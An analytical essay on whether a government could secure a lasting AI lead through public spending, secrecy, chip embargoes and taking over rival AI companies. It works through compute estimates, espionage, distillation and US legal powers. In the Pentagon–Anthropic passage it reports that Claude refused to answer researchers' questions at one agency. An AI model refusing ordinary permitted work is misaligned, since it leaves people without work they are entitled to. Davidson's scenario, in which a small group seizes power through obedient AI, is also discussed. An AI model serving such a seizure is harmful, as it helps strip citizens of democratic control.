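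A second calculation uses projected Nvidia sales and assumes the project gets nearly all the AI chips in the United States. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho's final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They thought this would put the project about two years ahead of the existing trend.

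The two answers are close because $244 billion a year is roughly what Berg and Ho expected American companies to spend on Nvidia's hardware anyway. Much of the project's lead comes from combining the companies' compute. That alone would bring progress forward by about a year and give the project four to five times as much compute as the largest existing one.

Private spending has since overtaken the budget that Berg and Ho imagined for a national project. According to Finance.ua, SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. No national project has started, and to meet the 2027 date, a government that began one next year would probably have to use chips that companies had already bought. It might still be late, because developers usually test their methods in a series of smaller training runs before a very large one, and Berg and Ho warn that money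 may not shorten those smaller runs much.

### Power, land and a guaranteed buyer

Some companies already have money they can't spend fast enough. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late delivering data centre capacity, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Faster permits or a connection to the electricity grid might help such a company more than a grant.

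Berg and Ho's training run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. They estimate that the new generating capacity would cost only about $8 billion, but power plants of over 3 gigawatts have historically taken about five years to build. The US government could get the power sooner under the Defense Production Act, which lets it put urgent orders ahead of other customers' and, on Berg and Ho's reading, requisition electricity from existing plants. The Manhattan Project had a similar right to priority for its orders, and it also forced homeowners off land it wanted.

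A state can also promise to buy whatever the project makes. The government was the only customer that mattered for the atomic bomb and the moon landing, so neither programme had to appeal to private buyers. Federal energy research after the 1973 oil shock had to produce things that private buyers wanted. It cost $118 billion over 35 years in 2008 dollars, about as much as the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined, and the Congressional Research Service notes that observers generally regard it as less successful. Its goals were also less clear than building a bomb or landing on the moon, and a programme to build superintelligence might have similarly unclear goals.

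A guaranteed purchase could serve the same purpose as Kokotajlo's tax by paying an AI company even if it kept its best model off the market. But present US policy favours selling. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) says that the administration is speeding up innovation, infrastructure and deregulation, and seeking global dominance through technology exports. Exports bring in money for research, but exporting technology is nearly the opposite of hoarding it.

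### When public money would change the outcome

Public money adds very little compute if investors would have paid for the same chips. If the government gives a company $50 billion and the company raises $50 billion less from investors, the government may get shares or influence, but the company has no more compute than it would have had otherwise.

Even if state spending adds to private investment, it may not buy much more compute in total. Prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026 after decades of decline, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, and businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers. Suppose a state project spends $256 billion a year alongside the four companies' $730 billion, and chipmakers can't increase production.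 The state would get about a quarter of the chips and the companies would get about a quarter fewer than otherwise, so the state's project would advance partly by slowing down the country's own companies.

The earlier rough calculation from Kokotajlo's 30% mark suggests how much a state would have to spend. The four companies, SpaceX and China are together investing about $957 billion in 2026, if Radar Digital's figure for China is right. A new project would need about $410 billion a year to make up 30% of the total. That is 1.3% of US GDP, more than three times the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. If the others spent only half of their money on research and the state spent all of its own on it, the state would need about $205 billion, or 0.6% of GDP, which is within the range of NASA's past share.

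Spending is a crude measure of research, and a new project would start without the chips and staff that the companies already have. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years, so much of what it bought before 2026 is still running. A state that started from nothing would need to spend at this level for several years to reach 30% of the compute, unless it took over an existing project.

Public money would make the most difference to a project that private investors won't fund. That could be a project that sells nothing by choice, one in a country where private capital is scarce, or almost any frontier project after a crash. If investors cut their funding for AI companies, a state that kept spending could buy chips cheaply and hire the researchers they laid off, so its share of the world's research would rise even on a fixed budget. A tax on AI sales would bring in much less by then,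 so the government would have to borrow or take the money from something else.

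## Whether secrecy and embargoes can keep rivals behind

A state that pays for a large share of the world's AI research gains little if its rivals have the results a few months later. AI companies already keep their best methods private, and the US government restricts chip sales to China, which gives us some evidence of how long these measures delay rivals.

### How far behind the followers are

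Researchers measure a lead in time by finding when the leader first had a model as good as the follower's newest one. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored about 152. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored over 153, so on this comparison Moonshot was about five months behind. The method is rough, since Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap, running from 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and from 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro.

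Other groups have also made comparisons. CAISI (2026), a US government centre that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another Chinese company. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a figure based on dozens of tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists comparisons between models anyone can download, many of them Chinese, and closed models, which developers keep on their own servers.

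| Comparison | Period | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models (Epoch AI) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier (CAISI) | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Best Chinese and US models (80,000 Hours) | Late 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, general ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
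| Open-weight and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the general gap between open-weight and closed models at around three months, so there is no sign that it is closing. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML test, compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions that testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse and the gap look larger than it is.

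Some widely reported figures suggest that the gap has almost gone, but they are based on people's preferences in ordinary conversation, which are weak evidence of ability in hacking or weapons design. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a difference of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, an article on a trading news site, traces this to scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. The percentage means little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. The scores work like chess ratings, and a difference of 39 points means that people prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

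El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek judged Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, to have practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model. The magazine also asked seven models to build an online coffee shop, and most got every function working, so the test can't show which model is furthest ahead. But a joint American and British assessment found Kimi K3 much worse at hacking than the newest US models, according to Heffernan.

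The best estimate is therefore that China lags by about six to eight months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, thinks the lag may grow to as much as nine. Both figures exceed Kokotajlo's minimum for a decisive advantage, which is 0.3 years (about four months), but a gap measured at today's pace would take less time to close if progress sped up as much as he imagined.

A rival six months behind can also do a lot of harm. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that leads Epoch AI's hacking comparison, took Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users and turned them into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

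### Leads in earlier races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the gaps between leaders and runners-up in past technology races. Grace summarises his finding as a lead of a few months to a few years. The leads for some of the best-known Cold War firsts fall within that range.

| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
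| Two-stage hydrogen bomb test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |

The length of a lead depends on what counts as catching up. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a simpler bomb that got some of its power from fusion. If that counts as a hydrogen bomb, the gap was nine months instead of three years.

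The dates show that even a government's full effort has often failed to keep a determined rival more than a year behind. States ran both sides of all these races, so the dates can't show whether companies would have kept their leads for more or less time.

Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, a thesis for the US Air Force, asks why some military leads last longer than others. He compares early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth aircraft, considering the political situation, each country's industry and science, its security, and how well it fitted the new technology into its forces. The advantage from radar was among the shorter ones, while stealth gave a longer one. Brow notes that the United States developed stealth for use against the Soviet Union but then mostly used it against much weaker countries, beginning with Iraq. He expects an advantage over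 a country of similar ability to be shorter. Secrecy also becomes less useful once a country uses its new technology, because others then know it can be done.

### Whether a state keeps secrets better than a company

A private laboratory has to defend itself against foreign intelligence services while hiring quickly and competing with other companies. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy on AI and national security, spent a year investigating how well laboratories do this. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), they conclude that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory.

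Some of the Harrises' evidence is public. A former Google engineer stole AI trade secrets and passed them to Chinese firms, Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff, and a group backed by the Chinese state obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that opened encrypted data in the company's cloud. The rest comes from more than 100 interviews, many of them anonymous. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because spies were probably taking everything it did. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the Harrises also heard of an attack on a large American company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property.

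The public cases prove that theft happens, but not that China can take whatever it likes from every laboratory. Harris and Harris write that the United States has no lead to lose until the laboratories are secure, but a measured gap of six to eight months is evidence against this. If Chinese companies could obtain each new American model immediately and had the chips to run it, their own products should be nearly as good. But Chinese intelligence might keep a stolen model to itself, and tests of public models would not reveal it.

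Companies have also become somewhat more careful. Google DeepMind told members of Congress in 2023 that it was reconsidering what to publish because of how China might use it, according to The Washington Times (2024). The Harrises accept that most leading laboratories have improved their security since 2024, but don't think the improvement is nearly enough. A former OpenAI researcher they spoke to guessed that companies do too little because spending heavily on security may put them behind competitors, and they expect only a light penalty from the government if they neglect it. A state bears more of the harm from a theft than a company does, so it has more reason to prevent one.

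The Manhattan Project had Soviet spies in it despite strict secrecy. At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb, the US Army fenced off the site, read the scientists' mail, and told most workers only what their jobs required. At least three people there still gave secrets to the Soviet Union. The most useful was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team. He described the plutonium bomb in detail in June 1945, before the Americans had tested it, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. Historians commonly estimate that the spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

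The Soviet Union needed four more years despite Fuchs's spying because it still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. By contrast, a finished AI model is just a large file on a computer, as Aschenbrenner points out in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness*. A thief needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

A rival that steals a method still needs time to use it. Bostrom thought that even a project that could watch the leader closely would need months to change its approach. One of Grace's readers asked why such a project couldn't simply run the leader's code. Another answered that the project might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers.

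Even with government guards and vetting, a state project would start with many of the same weaknesses as a private company. The Harrises say that American data centres depend on components made in China, which could be built to allow spying or sabotage, and that replacing these suppliers would take years. Many researchers at the leading laboratories are Chinese nationals, whom strict vetting might exclude, and the Harrises warn that Chinese intelligence also uses people with relatives in China, including US citizens. Governments also lose secrets. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from the background checks it uses to decide whom to trust.

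On this evidence, a state could probably make theft slower and more expensive than a company could, but it could not count on preventing theft for years.

### Chip controls since 2022

An embargo on chips can make secrecy more effective, because a rival that steals a model may lack the chips to make full use of it. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences, most of which it would refuse, to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing the H800, which exchanged data with other chips slowly enough to comply with the rules. The department banned sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had a supply of H800s, and it reported using about 2,000 of them to train the model behind its sudden success in January 2025.

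The US government has since both tightened and loosened the rules. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, an even weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, then let sales resume within months. In early 2026 it allowed some sales in return for a share of the proceeds, and in November it moved to restrict the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Renting is hard to police because the chips never enter China.

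Restricted chips are also smuggled, although nobody knows exactly how many. According to Heffernan, Moonshot has been accused of training partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

It is hard to tell how much the controls have slowed China down, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have done without them. DW, the German broadcaster, writes that China has gone from as much as five years behind the United States to a few months behind, even though it could not buy the best chips. That would suggest that the controls failed, but Epoch AI's comparison, which begins in 2023, after the controls did, has never shown a gap wider than 14 months, and nobody has a similar measurement from before the controls.

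80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Segal's figures for May 2025 implied only five times as much, so either the gap has grown very quickly or the two estimates count different things.

A large advantage in compute gives only a short lead in time, because each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has estimated that a 16-fold advantage would put the United States about 13 months ahead if Chinese companies could not learn from American models. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so an embargo that doubled the advantage by halving China's compute would add only about three months to the lead.

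The embargo explains only part of that 16-fold difference. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies will spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, 7.5 times the $102 billion projected for the main Chinese ones. If compute were proportional to spending, the difference in budgets would account for about nine and a half of the 13 months, leaving three and a half for the embargo and everything else. This probably understates the embargo's effect, since some Chinese companies may be spending less because they can't buy the chips they want.

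### Copying a model through its answers

The Chinese lag is about half of what one would expect from compute alone, mainly because followers learn from leaders. One way they do this is distillation, in which a company puts a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The company never sees the stronger model's file or code, so guarding the data centre doesn't prevent distillation.

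ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats distillation as one part of what it calls "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding close behind another. A company a few months behind can also skip experiments that failed elsewhere, buy the same training materials more cheaply, and learn about promising methods through spies, blog posts and parties in San Francisco. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. If that is right, perfect secrecy would roughly double the American lead, but only to a little more than a year.

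That estimate was calculated, because nobody has yet cut a follower off and measured the result. If the new restrictions on rented chips and the companies' defences against distillation work, the gap should begin to widen in 2027.

So far most limits on foreign access to AI models have come from companies. OpenAI stopped serving developers in China in July 2024, and Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control in September 2025. Customers can try to get around such limits with accounts in other countries. In January 2025 the US government published a rule that would have required licences to export the most advanced closed models themselves, but the new administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply.

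A developer can also limit copying by releasing its models later. In ChinaTalk's example, copying gives Chinese laboratories about six months of progress. If American laboratories held each new model back for an extra six months, the Chinese laboratories would have to learn from older models, and the real gap might stay the same or even widen. The American laboratories would lose sales during the delay. A single laboratory could not achieve much by delaying alone, because Chinese companies could learn from any competitor that kept releasing its models on time. A government could impose the same delay on all American laboratories.

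### The cost of an embargo

Restricting sales also gives customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase have adopted Chinese models and run them on local servers, according to El Financiero. Price is a large part of the appeal. In Bloomberg Businessweek's test, building the coffee shop cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5 and $11.91 with Kimi K3. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. If American companies choose Chinese models even when they can buy the best American ones, foreign companies that had lost access to American AI would have little reason to wait to get it back.

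This is one reason the White House promotes technology exports while the Commerce Department restricts them. The two policies are compatible if the exports go to friendly countries and stay there. But a Chinese customer may use a chip in a friendly country remotely, and anyone who can use an American model can copy some of what it does.

An embargo can also provoke retaliation. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, electronics and some chipmaking machinery. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two other metals that chipmakers use, and at the end of 2024 it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and some carmakers soon ran out of magnets and had to stop production lines.

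China announced much wider controls that October, which would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. Three weeks later Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China suspended the new controls, and in return the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its own export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

The shortages of 2025 did not visibly slow American AI laboratories, so these episodes are better evidence about bargaining than about AI. But the episodes do show why a government can't assume that an embargo will affect only its rival, especially when data centres at home contain so many Chinese parts.

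### Britain's machinery laws

Britain made the longest attempt to keep an industrial revolution to itself. An act of 1719 punished people who recruited skilled British workers to practise their trades abroad. Parliament banned the export of tools for making wool and silk in 1750, then extended the ban to tools for cotton and linen in 1774 and to many ironworking tools in the 1780s. It gave workers the right to emigrate in 1824 and repealed the last restrictions on exporting machinery in 1843.

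Samuel Slater was one of those who got out of Britain. He had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's machines. He memorised what he needed, told nobody his trade, and sailed for New York in 1789. An American merchant, Moses Brown, had already bought spinning machines based on British designs but could not get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them, and by the end of 1790 a mill in Rhode Island was spinning cotton by water power. In 1799 William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, began building machines for wool manufacturers in what is now Belgium, which became one of the first industrial regions on the continent.

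The technology spread despite the laws, but slowly. Arkwright had patented his spinning machine in 1769, more than twenty years before Slater's mill opened. The laws may explain only a little of that delay. Machines were hard to build without experienced mechanics, wages and fuel costs differed between countries, and the United States spent much of the period at war with Britain or recovering from it. Brown's useless machines suggest that skilled workers' knowledge was harder to export than the equipment. AI could remove this source of delay, because copying a model also copies much of its skill.

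Britain also became far richer than its neighbours while people were getting around the laws. Its share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, according to Forethought. Davidson uses this figure to argue that a country leading in AI could outgrow everyone else.

### How a country might outgrow the world

Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could then use its output to build more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. A bigger economy would therefore grow faster than a smaller one, and its growth would keep accelerating.

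His model gives each country's output at time t as

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is the country's output at the start and k is a constant that sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The formula comes from assuming that an economy's growth rate at any moment equals k times its output at that moment. Doubling the output doubles the growth rate as well.

As an invented example, suppose the leader starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with 40, time is measured in years, and k is 1/6000.

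| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Rivals' output | Rivals' growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 1% | 40 | 0.7% | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 2% | 60 | 1% | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 10% | 100 | 1.7% | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 100% | 118 | 2% | 98% |

For most of a century the leader's share rises slowly, and then very fast. In year 100 the formula divides by zero and the leader's output becomes infinite, so the model must fail before then. Real growth would slow as the country ran short of energy, land or new ideas. The model is useful only for showing how a moderate lead could become overwhelming before growth reached those limits.

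Secrecy and embargoes can keep rivals behind only if the leader starts with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, and if the other three quarters traded among themselves, their larger combined economy would outgrow it. Davidson thinks AI could lift the American share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's eightfold rise. This figure makes sense if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since eight times a quarter would exceed world output. The ratio would rise from one third to eight thirds, giving the United States a 73% share. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

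The leader must also be willing to give up trade, which would hurt because no country can make everything it needs. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would still produce more than half of the world's total, and its lead would still grow. It would recover its earlier output in about 19 months if output doubled every year, or in about seven weeks if it doubled every month. He considers a gradual separation more likely than a sudden one. A leader this strong might not have to stop trading at all, because it could demand terms that preserved its lead.

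Davidson is least sure about the third condition, that the leader stops its technology from spreading. His formula assumes that countries learn nothing from each other. A rough way to add diffusion is to let each country's growth rate depend on its own output plus a fraction of the other's, where the fraction represents how much it can copy. In the 60 to 40 example, this changes how much the leader has to grow before it has 90% of world output.

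| How much each side copies from the other | Growth the leader needs to reach 90% |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16-fold |
| Half | About 680-fold |
| Nine tenths | Several quadrillion-fold |
| Everything | It stays at 60% |

An embargo that stops only a tenth of the copying achieves almost nothing in this version of the model. One that stops half might be enough, if the economy can grow several hundredfold before reaching physical limits.

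### Why only a government could try it

Davidson suspects that stopping the technology from spreading might be extremely hard. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more compute on each answer. He thinks the graph alone made reasoning models much easier to reproduce. Physical products may be even harder to protect, since a rival needs only one robot to take apart.

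Trade would also carry the technology abroad. A country that leads in AI will have plenty of cheap intellectual work to sell, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are in other countries. An American company could earn a lot of money by using its AI to show workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots would then be in Germany, along with the machines that make the next generation of robots. If several American companies competed for the contract, the German manufacturer might also keep most of the profit.

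No single American company could prevent this by refusing to sell, because a competitor would take the business. A company can withhold its own technology, but only a government could forbid all American companies to sell. The government would have to block a huge number of profitable deals in software, machines and services, make its own citizens poorer for a while, and accept that some customers would turn to China instead.

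Davidson doubts that the United States would normally make such an effort, because many Americans would object to shutting other democracies out of trade to dominate them. He thinks a small group that had seized power might do it, using obedient AI to run the government and control the economy. He considers it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend the present chip controls and deny advanced AI to authoritarian countries. China could lead a similar bloc if it were ahead.

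If a bloc with 51% of the world economy can outgrow the other 49%, then members with just over half of the bloc's economy could later outgrow the other members. Countries that foresaw this might refuse to join, although a shared ideology or a binding commitment could reassure them. Within a single country, the government could stop any part of the economy from breaking away.

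## Whether a state can take over rival AI projects

A government that can keep AI from its rivals can also try to take over the projects that already have it. How much taking them over lengthens the government's lead depends on who the next competitor is.

Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of two other American companies and seven months ahead of the best Chinese one. If the US government merges the three American companies, the lead over the nearest rival grows from two months to seven without any technical progress. The merged project also has more compute. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies that each doubling of compute adds about three months to a lead, so combining three companies of equal size would add about five months once the project had trained new models on all the chips. Berg and Ho expected a bigger gain, of about a year.

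The gain in ideas is harder to predict, because the companies may have discovered the same things. If each of the three has 60 secret methods, with 20 known to all of them and the rest known to only one company, the merged project has 140. If 50 are known to all of them, it has only 80.

### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept contracts for national defence and put urgent government orders ahead of other customers'. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to get medical supplies. The rules let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale. An AI company could argue that a model without its usual safeguards is a product it doesn't supply, but it is unclear how a court would rule.

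The original Defense Production Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The government could use the remaining powers to move one project to the front of the queue for chips, or perhaps to get a copy of a model. The favoured project would gain much more on its American competitors than on Chinese ones, since most of the chips would have gone to American AI companies anyway.

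Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use. Congress has to authorise the taking, and the Constitution requires fair compensation, usually the market price. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property, so the power probably extends to an AI company's models and methods. Compensation would be very expensive. Anthropic, one of the three leading companies, was worth almost $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a news story. That is about 30% of what the federal government spends in a year. Paying for the company also wouldn't secure its staff, because they could resign.

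A US president with the backing of Congress can take control of competing private companies. In December 1917, Woodrow Wilson took over most of the country's railways under a law passed the year before. His administration ran the competing lines as one system and returned them to their owners in 1920.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do this. No law authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power a few years earlier.

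*Youngstown*, which lawyers cite as a limit on presidents, would make an unauthorised seizure of an AI company very risky. But the Supreme Court ruled eight weeks after Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills. A lower court had ruled against him after three weeks, and the government kept the mills while it appealed. If AI were making research 100 times faster, eight weeks would bring about fifteen years of progress at the ordinary rate. The government could also copy the company's model before giving it back.

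### Contracts, shares and arranged mergers

Governments have brought about mergers without owning any of the companies. In 1993 Pentagon officials told the heads of the big defence companies over dinner that the shrinking budget could not support them all. Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta two years later, and the number of main aerospace and defence contractors eventually fell from 51 to 5.

The Pentagon could do this because it was by far the biggest customer. It is a much less important customer to AI companies. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and $200 million is 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's value at its stock market debut.

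The government could also offer the companies relief from antitrust law. Its competition authorities could approve a merger they would normally oppose, and the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. OpenAI's charter promises that the company will stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start assisting it if the project comes close to building AGI first, though OpenAI would presumably decide whether a project qualified.

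An equity stake does less to combine rival projects. If the government owned 5% of each of the three leading companies, it would receive some of the profits and perhaps a vote, but the companies would still keep secrets from one another and none would be further ahead. A larger stake, or a golden share with a veto, might make a later merger easier to arrange.

### The Communist Party and Chinese companies

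China's leaders face fewer legal obstacles. Communist Party rules call for a branch in any company with at least three Party members, and a 2017 law requires organisations to help the intelligence services. Chinese courts are unlikely to stop the Party from taking over an AI company.

In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. The payments company had expected to raise more than $34 billion. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised financial regulators in a speech the month before, and he later gave up control of the company. In 2021 a state-backed firm bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board. The US government's stake in Intel is about 10% and came without a board seat.

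The Party has not used this authority to combine leading Chinese AI developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are still separate companies. One reason may be the losses that followed when regulators cracked down on Ant and other technology companies. Alibaba, which owned a third of Ant, lost more than two thirds of its market value in two years, though China's pandemic restrictions and slowing economy also contributed. By February 2025 Xi Jinping was meeting Ma and other founders to encourage private business.

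If China did merge its developers, the American lead would shrink. By the same rule of thumb, combining three Chinese companies of equal size would gain China about five months, most of the six to eight months by which it lags. An American merger that prompted a Chinese one might therefore leave the gap between the countries unchanged.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government's fight with Anthropic in 2026 shows how far the government can go against an unwilling company without trying to seize it. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March, after talks collapsed, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, barred Anthropic from the department's supply chain under two laws, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion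 Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon could then tell its contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the first was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. She called it "illegal and baseless" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one.

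The courts could disagree because the laws differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person". The majority in Washington therefore thought the Pentagon did not need to show that Anthropic was hostile, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

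Hegseth had worried that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation and get people killed, and the majority found this reasonable. Claude had already refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could tamper with the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority still thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. This reasoning could apply to any company that trains its own models and limits how the military may use them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly says that agencies might now use the law against other American suppliers.

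In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided yet, so the exclusion still stands as of December.

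Unlike Beijing, which stopped Ant's listing, the Pentagon let Anthropic's go ahead. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The next day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for war.

The exclusion leaves Anthropic with its chips, staff and methods, so it does not increase anyone's technical lead. It also cuts the military off from one of the three leading projects, at least for the military's main work. If other companies accept the Pentagon's terms to avoid the same treatment, that may help the Pentagon more than the exclusion itself.

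### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has been gentler with the industry as a whole, relying on a voluntary accord from September 2026 that Trump called "morally binding". Company representatives met officials in December to discuss next steps, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The companies are due to have internal teams monitoring their models, and outside auditors, by the end of the year. The White House says an independent committee, which will judge whether the companies are keeping the accord, should meet by 31 January 2027.

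In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but so far it is a committee. Michael is one of its leaders. It has 120 days, until around the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them. Its charter calls for ways to improve the government's response to AI incidents "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It will not do its own AI research, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

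The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. It will coordinate prosecutions involving AI, including cases of misuse by foreign states, and represent the department in dealings with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Prosecuting people who steal from American AI companies could help those companies keep their lead a little longer.

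This gives officials people who know the companies and a better view of what the companies' models can do, both of which they would need if they later decided to take over a project. It doesn't let officials decide what a company trains, and it doesn't combine one company's work with another's. Clayton wants the United States to lead because "the risk of not being first is high", which could become an argument for a takeover if China caught up.

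### A forecast of one in three

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour online workshop, held before the events of 2026, in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy tried to estimate how likely a government project is. The policy experts' experience included the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the government divisions of two AI companies.

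The workshop's organisers asked about "AIR-10", an AI system that makes leading researchers ten times faster at finding better methods and designs for AI. One test would be to give some teams ten weeks without recent AI and others one week with the system, then have judges compare the results without knowing which was which. The organisers counted a project as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and acquired the system at the end.

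In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, experts and forecasters estimated on average a 34% chance that a government-led project would be the first to develop AIR-10, assuming that someone in the United States did so by the end of 2035. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Across both groups, the 90% confidence ranges ran from 11% to 61% on average.

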